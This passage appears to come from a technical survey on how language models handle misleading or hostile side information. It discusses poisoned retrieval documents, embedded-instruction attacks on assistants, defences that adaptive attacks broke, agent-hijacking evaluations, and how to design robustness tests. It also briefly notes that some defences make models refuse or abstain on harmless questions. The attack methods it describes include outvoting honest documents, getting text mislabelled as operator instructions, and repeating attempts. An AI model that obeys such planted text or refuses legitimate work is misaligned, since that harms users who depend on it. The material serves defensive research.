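For example, suppose a search finds ten documents about a brown mushroom. Seven lead the model to answer "poisonous", two lead it to answer "edible", and one doesn't help. An attacker then gets her own documents into the top ten in place of some of the originals. In the worst case, each of hers leads the model to answer "edible" and replaces one that led it to answer "poisonous".

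| Bad documents | Votes for "poisonous" | Votes for "edible" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Poisonous |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Poisonous |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Poisonous |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Edible |

The certificate here tolerates two bad documents, regardless of what they contain or how much the attacker knows about the system. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest documents is greater than the number of bad ones.

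Free-text answers need a different rule, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" would count as different votes. Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each answer, keep those that appear in enough answers, and have the model answer again from the keywords alone. They tested this with Mistral-7B on questions about the news, using ten documents per question. Without an attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. With one bad document, the method guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions. It answered 72% correctly against the embedded instructions they tried, while the ordinary system answered 5% correctly. The guaranteed figure is lower because it covers every possible attack. It falls to zero when five of the ten documents are bad.

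The defence made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. It also reduced the quality of longer texts. Under the keyword rule, the score for biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Questions that require facts from several documents are also a problem because no prompt contains all the facts. Putting three documents in each prompt can recover some accuracy, but then one bad document spoils the group's answer. These tests used models that are now old. Newer ones may give better answers from single documents, which would raise the guaranteed accuracy.

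The vote also counts each document separately, even if several come from the same source, so an attacker with three websites gets three votes. Grouping documents by source, as Liu and colleagues recommend, helps only if someone can tell which sites are controlled by the same party.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts small sets of documents into points that represent their meaning, finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the points, and answers from the set at its centre. This avoids generating an answer for every document, but it requires more than half of the sets to be free of bad documents. With ten documents grouped in pairs, two bad documents leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough, but three leave only 21. With sets of three, even two bad documents are too many, because only 56 of the 120 sets are clean. In one test with 20% of the documents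 poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. However, the method is proven only to limit how far an attacker can shift the meaning of the selected text, which doesn't ensure a correct answer, and it isn't designed to stop embedded instructions.

Neither method can protect an assistant that reads a single email and acts on it, because there is nothing to outvote the email.

### Separating instructions from data

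The easiest way to separate instructions from data is to label each and tell the model to follow only the instructions. On a set of tasks where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger warnings in the prompt cut the success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models became less useful. Separate programs that screen text for attacks lowered it only to about 44%.

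Such results can fail to hold when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. They tailored their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, and against most of the defences the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the 12 marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The 14.3% that Nguyen and colleagues measured is therefore probably too optimistic for a determined attacker.

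StruQ, another of the 12, uses special markers and trains the model to follow them. The separation still depends on the model, which may not follow the markers.

A firmer approach enforces the separation in the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues mention one such design, plan-then-execute. The assistant chooses its actions based on the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, and the software then blocks any other action. If the plan is to read today's email and send a summary to the user, a hostile message can't add a payment, however the attacker words it. The plan must also fix the recipient, or the message might supply a different one.

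This design protects the choice of actions but not the content, so the hostile message could still distort the summary. It also rules out useful requests such as "do what the builder's email asks", because the right actions depend on text the assistant has not yet read.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to prioritise some sources over others. Typically the operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in documents or tool outputs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this idea to Wallace and colleagues in 2024. It notes that models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and that nobody knows whether they can generalise to many more. A company whose assistant receives messages from managers, staff, customers and other programs may need more levels.

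This training lets a model keep using documents as evidence, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level method that resolves more conflicts correctly than standard training, with far fewer unnecessary refusals.

Training does not guarantee protection against new attacks, and some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on it. OpenAI now trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses and uses its attacks to make other models more robust. This should help more than training on a fixed list of attacks, but a model that resists one attacker may still fail against another.

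The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model's training increases the influence of any text that software labels as privileged. If an attacker can get a document mislabelled as an instruction from the operator, the defence gives that document more influence over the model.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested whether presenting untrusted text as the output of a tool would make models more wary of it, and found that in some cases they gave it more weight instead. The paper suggests that this may happen because tools are usually right in training data. A search result or a calculation is often a better source of facts than the user, but it should have no authority to give instructions, so a model needs to learn which sources to believe separately from which to obey.

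## Designing a robustness test

Two of the defences in the last section looked nearly perfect against a fixed list of attacks and almost useless against attacks that adapted to them, so the design of a test can decide its result. A tester who wants a result they can trust should work in this order:

1. Fix the baseline arm. An arm is one version of the input, and the baseline arm is the one without side information.
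2. Choose the faults, and write down the property that the learner should have for each.
3. Build the inputs so that each faulty one differs from its control in only one way.
4. Set the doses, from none to more than the learner is likely to meet.
5. Decide the pass mark and the number of questions before seeing any results.
6. Run every arm on the same questions, and compare the arms question by question.

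The baseline arm needs at least two runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) that a language model can answer the same prompt differently depending on the hardware and the other requests in its batch, even with random sampling turned off. They cite differences of up to 9% in the accuracy of reasoning models. The answers that change between two baseline runs give a simple noise floor.

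| Information | Property to test |
|---|---|
| Useless | No answer changes more often than it does between two baseline runs |
| Redundant | An exact copy of something already in the input changes nothing |
| Mistaken | The loss stays within a stated bound at each size of error |
| Malicious | The damage stays under a cap, for a stated corruption fraction and number of attempts |
| Helpful | The learner gains at least a stated amount |

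### Changing one thing at a time

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build closely matched inputs. One type of question in the collection asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. In California on 1 January 2015, it was $9, and the helpful text states this. The false text is the same sentence with $10 in place of $9, so it has the same length, style and subject. A third text truthfully states that the wage was $10 on 1 January 2016, which does not answer the question. Both misleading texts therefore point to the same wrong answer.

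Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, on questions that each model had answered correctly without any text. The false text led the models to the wrong answer 75% of the time, and the true but inapplicable text 29% of the time. The gap doesn't measure the effect of falsehood alone, because the two texts also differ in date. They acknowledge that separating the two effects would require a fourth text that is both false and about the wrong date.

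Adding a false document makes a prompt longer, and length alone can change answers, so the control should contain neutral filler of the same length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how closely distracting records resembled the right one. Every prompt had 300 records, and the researchers padded each distractor to a fixed number of words. They placed the right record at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt equally often, and used each question once at every level of similarity.

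The position of a false text can matter more than the fault itself. When Wang and colleagues put both the correct text and the false one in the prompt, the models gave the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct text came first and 38.1% if the false text did. A tester who always put the correct text first would have concluded that the models were almost immune. The cause is less clear, because both texts came after the question, so the first text was also nearer to it. Putting the question at the end of half the prompts would separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being near the question.

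A tester can make most of the comparisons with three text slots in each prompt, rotating the kinds of text so that each appears equally often in every slot.

| Effect to measure | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Useless text | The question alone | Filler, filler, filler |
| Helpful text | Filler, filler, filler | Correct, filler, filler |
| Mistaken text | Filler, filler, filler | Wrong, filler, filler |
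| Mistaken text beside helpful text | Correct, filler, filler | Correct, wrong, filler |
| A copy | Correct, wrong, filler | Correct, wrong, copy of the wrong text |
| An attack | Correct, filler, filler | Correct, attacker's text, filler |

The test for copies includes a rival claim because repetition has the most influence when claims conflict. Another test for redundant information is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with its first answer in the prompt. That answer adds no evidence, but *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell on a set of factual questions.

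Faults can also have different effects in combination than they do alone. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a full factorial design, which tests every combination. The researchers varied the format, persona and urgency that a prompt demanded, and ran all 27 combinations on the same 164 programming problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 evaluations. A tester who can't run that many could test only the combinations that are likely in practice, such as a wrong claim that several sources repeat.

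Someone should also check the materials, because a swapped answer can leave a sentence ungrammatical, and a supposedly wrong answer may turn out to be right. Wang and colleagues screened every item with two models that weren't part of the test. A human reviewer removed 64 of the 266 items that at least one model flagged.

### Making sure that ignoring everything fails

A robustness test must include helpful side information and require the learner to benefit from it. If the test only checked for harm, a learner that ignores all side information would pass, as we saw with wrong hints.

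Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together. Otherwise a remedy can look much better than it is. They tried telling the models to answer only from text that applied to the question, and to abstain if there was none or if the texts conflicted. When the text was true but inapplicable, this cut the rate of misled answers from 29% to 15%, but abstentions rose from 12% to 78% and correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. The instruction required abstaining in this case, but the models had answered these questions correctly without any help. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the text was correct and applicable.

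The helpful texts should come from the same kinds of sources as the harmful ones and look like them. If all the wrong claims in a test come from social media and all the right ones from government agencies, a learner can pass by looking only at the source of each claim.

The tester can check a pass mark the way earlier sections checked specifications, by trying it on learners that should fail. Two such learners are easy to build, one that ignores all the side information and one that always follows the most recent piece. If either passes, the test needs changing.

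### Doses and the curve they produce

The dose might be the length of the useless text, the number of copies, the size of an error or the share of documents an attacker controls. A test should include a dose of zero, the amount expected in normal use, and a much larger amount. When the range is wide, it helps to multiply the dose at each step. For example, Zhang and colleagues put 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of nonsense before questions. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising over the whole range, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100 tokens, a difference that a single dose couldn't have revealed.

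Increasing the amount of one kind of evidence must not reduce the amount of another. Suppose each prompt has ten documents, four of which give the right answer. If the tester replaces some of those four with documents that give a wrong answer, accuracy may fall because there is more false evidence or because there is less true evidence. Replacing filler documents instead keeps the amount of true evidence constant.

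A graph of this test would plot accuracy against the number of wrong documents. A horizontal line would mark the baseline of 60%, the learners' accuracy without any documents. The table gives invented results for three learners.

| Wrong documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting learner | 90% | 89% | 87% | 80% | 52% | 31% | 30% |
| Cautious learner | 82% | 81% | 79% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
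| Learner that ignores documents | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trusting learner's curve starts 30 points above the baseline, which is its benefit from good documents. It is nearly flat up to two wrong documents, then drops steeply as their number reaches that of the right ones. It crosses the baseline between three and four wrong documents. Beyond that point, the learner would do better with no documents. The curve levels off 30 points below the baseline.

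The cautious learner's curve starts lower and slopes more gently, and it never falls more than 3 points below the baseline. The left end of each curve shows consistency, the slope shows smoothness, and the lowest point shows robustness, but only to the faults tested.

Which learner is better depends on how often prompts contain many wrong documents. If every prompt has either no wrong documents or six, the trusting learner is 8 points more accurate on prompts with none and 27 points less accurate on prompts with six. It has the higher average accuracy unless more than about 23% of prompts have six. If an attacker decides which prompts get wrong documents, the cautious learner is the safer choice.

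Accuracy does not always fall steadily as misleading information is added. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a test that added 1, 10 or 20 sentences of misleading text to medical questions. GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B did worse as the text got longer. Extra length did less and less additional harm to Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which partly recovered with text about unusual cases. The test could not have shown this difference between models with only two lengths of text.

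A curve can also fall for reasons unrelated to the dose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines how accuracy declines as a model's answer gets longer. Part of the decline occurs because mistakes accumulate in the answer and lead to new ones. Controlling for those mistakes made the curve fall less, but it still levelled off at about the same length.

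Curves for two learners are comparable only if they use the same measure of error, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A forecast that is wrong by five days is off by 50% for a ten-day ski season but by 5% for a 100-day season. A learner's performance could therefore seem to decline smoothly on one scale and abruptly on the other.

### Damaging a chess theory by degrees

Researchers were damaging side information in measured steps long before language models existed. In *The Utility of Knowledge in Inductive Learning*, Pazzani and Kibler (1992) tested this with FOCL, a program that learns logical rules from examples. A user can also give FOCL a domain theory, a set of rules about the subject that may be incomplete or wrong. The task was to recognise illegal chess positions involving two kings and a white rook. One correct rule is that a position is illegal if two pieces stand on the same square.

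The researchers first put four errors into a correct theory, including the assumption that a king can also move like a knight. The damaged theory classified 76.2% of positions correctly, but FOCL still learned faster with it than with no theory. In one run, FOCL found a completely correct set of rules after testing 705 possible conditions, compared with 72 when it had the correct theory and 1,296 when it had none.

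Pazzani and Kibler then damaged the theory at random in four ways, increasing the number of changes step by step and averaging 20 trials for each setting:

- Removing a condition from a rule, which makes the rule too broad.
- Removing a whole rule, so that the theory misses some illegal positions.
- Adding a random condition, which makes a rule too narrow.
- Adding a random rule, which makes the theory call some legal positions illegal.

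These trials measured how much FOCL searched instead of how accurate it was. With 641 training examples, its final rules were always more than 99% accurate, so accuracy would have barely differed between trials. FOCL tolerated extra rules most easily because it could choose the good ones. The other kinds of damage were harder because it had to make up for them by learning from examples. Even with all four kinds mixed together, FOCL searched less than it did without a theory.

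The results so far suggest that FOCL can cope with very poor advice, but it did worse with a theory built on faulty basic relations than with no theory. Pazzani and Kibler made this theory by replacing its basic relations with faulty ones. For example, they replaced "equal" with a relation that held for only half of the equal pairs and also treated 7 and 8 as equal. The theory was 78% accurate, slightly better than the one with four errors, but its faults were harder to repair. FOCL could repair a rule by adding or dropping a condition, but with a faulty relation it had to learn the same conditions separately for the cases the relation covered and for those it missed.

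Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of the dose. A tester should include several kinds of error at each level of accuracy, preferably some that the learner's method can't easily repair. Pazzani and Kibler also tried a version of FOCL that used the theory only when it looked better than what the program could learn by itself. With the faulty relations, this version performed as well as it did without a theory, but only because it ignored the theory.

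The amount of training data matters too. Pazzani and Kibler gave 20 irrelevant predicates to FOIL, the program on which they based FOCL. With 60 training examples, FOIL's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.1%, but with 641 examples it fell only from 99.3% to 99.0%. A tester should use about as much data as the learner will have in practice.

### Paired trials and the pass mark

Suppose a tester runs 500 questions with and without a distractor. With the distractor, 25 answers that were right become wrong and 15 that were wrong become right, for a net loss of ten correct answers, or 2 percentage points. The tester needs to know whether chance could explain this loss.

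McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 40 answers that changed. If the distractor had no effect on average accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a break or a repair, like the toss of a coin. With b breaks and c repairs, the test calculates

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (25 − 15)/√40 ≈ 1.6.

By convention, a result counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, which chance would produce in either direction 5% of the time. The 2-point loss therefore isn't distinguishable from chance. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test when looking only for harm. It calculates the probability of getting at least 25 heads in 40 coin tosses, which is 7.7%.

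With 1,000 questions and the same rates, there would be 50 breaks and 30 repairs. Then z is 20/√80, or about 2.2, and the exact probability is under 2%. The loss is still 2 points, but now there is reasonable evidence that it is real.

Pairing the two runs removes most of the variation in scores, which comes from some questions being harder than others. If the tester treated the runs as separate samples of 1,000 questions, with accuracy around 70%, z would be only about 1.0 and the loss would look like noise.

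But 1,000 questions would be too few to plan for. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number required. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss δ at the usual threshold, when a share f of the answers change, it amounts to

N ≈ 7.85(f − δ²)/δ².

Here f is 0.08 and δ is 0.02, so the tester needs about 1,560 questions. With only 1,000, the tester has about a 61% chance of detecting a real loss of 2 points.

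A learner should pass only if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies below a set limit. Finding no significant harm isn't enough, because a very small test would hardly ever detect any. Suppose the limit is 3 points. With 500 questions, the 95% interval in our example runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5. With 1,000, it runs from a loss of 0.3 to a loss of 3.7. Although the first result is "not significant", the learner fails both times because both intervals extend past the limit.

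Strict limits take many questions to verify. If a distractor has no average effect but still changes 8% of the answers, the tester needs about 700 questions for an 80% chance of confirming that the loss is under 3 points. Confirming that it is under 1 point takes about 6,300.

Shao and colleagues planned for this by registering their comparisons before running any model. For one comparison, they also registered how precise the result had to be, with a bound of ±0.0046. The measured difference was 0.0004, with an interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031. They could therefore conclude that any difference was tiny, which is more informative than saying they hadn't found one.

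Choosing the pass mark in advance also stops testers from picking the dose or measure that gives the result they like best. A tester who tries four faults at four doses makes 16 comparisons. Even if none of the faults harms the learner, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 16 and require a p-value below about 0.3% for each comparison.

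If 50 questions rely on the same document, they don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. Kotawala examined the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably if the questions were independent, and six were too small once he allowed for similarities within subjects. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related questions when estimating uncertainty.

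### Letting attackers adapt

Passing a test that changes inputs at random is weak evidence that a learner can withstand malicious changes. If 1,000 random changes cause no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would cause one. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the test had only a 1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who understands the learner can search for a harmful change directly.

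The same problem arises in ordinary software testing. The database in Zhou and colleagues' example should return the last value written before a request, but a faulty one might return a value written between the request and the reply. A test can expose this fault only if it writes a value in that interval. Random sequences of operations may rarely do this, so Zhou and colleagues generate tests from a description of the correct order of events.

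Attackers can do the same with a description of the defence. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much difference this makes. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested assistants based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three environments they weren't designed for.

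The held-back tasks are important because an attack, like a learner, can overfit the examples used to develop it. Repeated attempts are important too, since CAISI found that the average success rate on five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Tasks also differed widely, which the average does not show. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program each count as one success, but the second could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A separate limit for each kind of damage is therefore better than one limit on the average.

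The tester should finalise the defence, explain it to the attackers, and let them try attacks and see the results. The report should state how much time, computing power and access the attackers had. If the designer then changes the defence, the attackers need to try again, because their old attacks were not adapted to the new version.

### How tests mislead

Most misleading results leave some sign that a tester can check for:

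- Averages that cancel. In the example with 500 questions, average accuracy fell by only 2 points, although 8% of the answers changed. The sign is an instability well above the noise floor while the average hardly moves.
- Low baselines. A learner that is seldom right has little to lose. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the estimated chance of a correct continuation fell by 69 points as answers got longer if everything before it was right, and by 23 points if everything before it was wrong. The second fall looks smaller, but it started from 25%, so it removed over nine tenths of the accuracy there was. Dividing the loss by the baseline reveals the problem.
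- Lucky baselines. Testers often keep only the questions that a model answered correctly at first, but some of those answers were guesses, which almost any change to the prompt could turn wrong. The measured harm then shrinks when the tester demands several correct baseline answers. When Wang and colleagues required a correct answer under three different orders of the options, the rate of answers misled by false text fell from 71% to 55%.
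- Contaminated benchmarks. A model that memorised the questions and answers in training can answer correctly without paying much attention to the prompt, so it seems robust. The sign is that both its accuracy and its robustness fall on newly written questions of the same kind, or on old ones with the names and numbers changed.
- Missing answers. The researchers who padded their distractors left failed requests out of their accuracy figures. This is reasonable if failures are random, but it can hide harm if one arm fails more often. Unequal numbers of valid answers are the warning. The tester can then count failures as errors and see whether the conclusion changes.
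- Compliance mistaken for benefit. As we have seen, two of the models that Shao and colleagues tested obeyed an instruction perfectly while their forecasts got worse. A test that scored only obedience would have given them full marks. The sign is a paired gain that is zero or negative while compliance is high, so the tester has to score the answers against the truth as well as against the rule.
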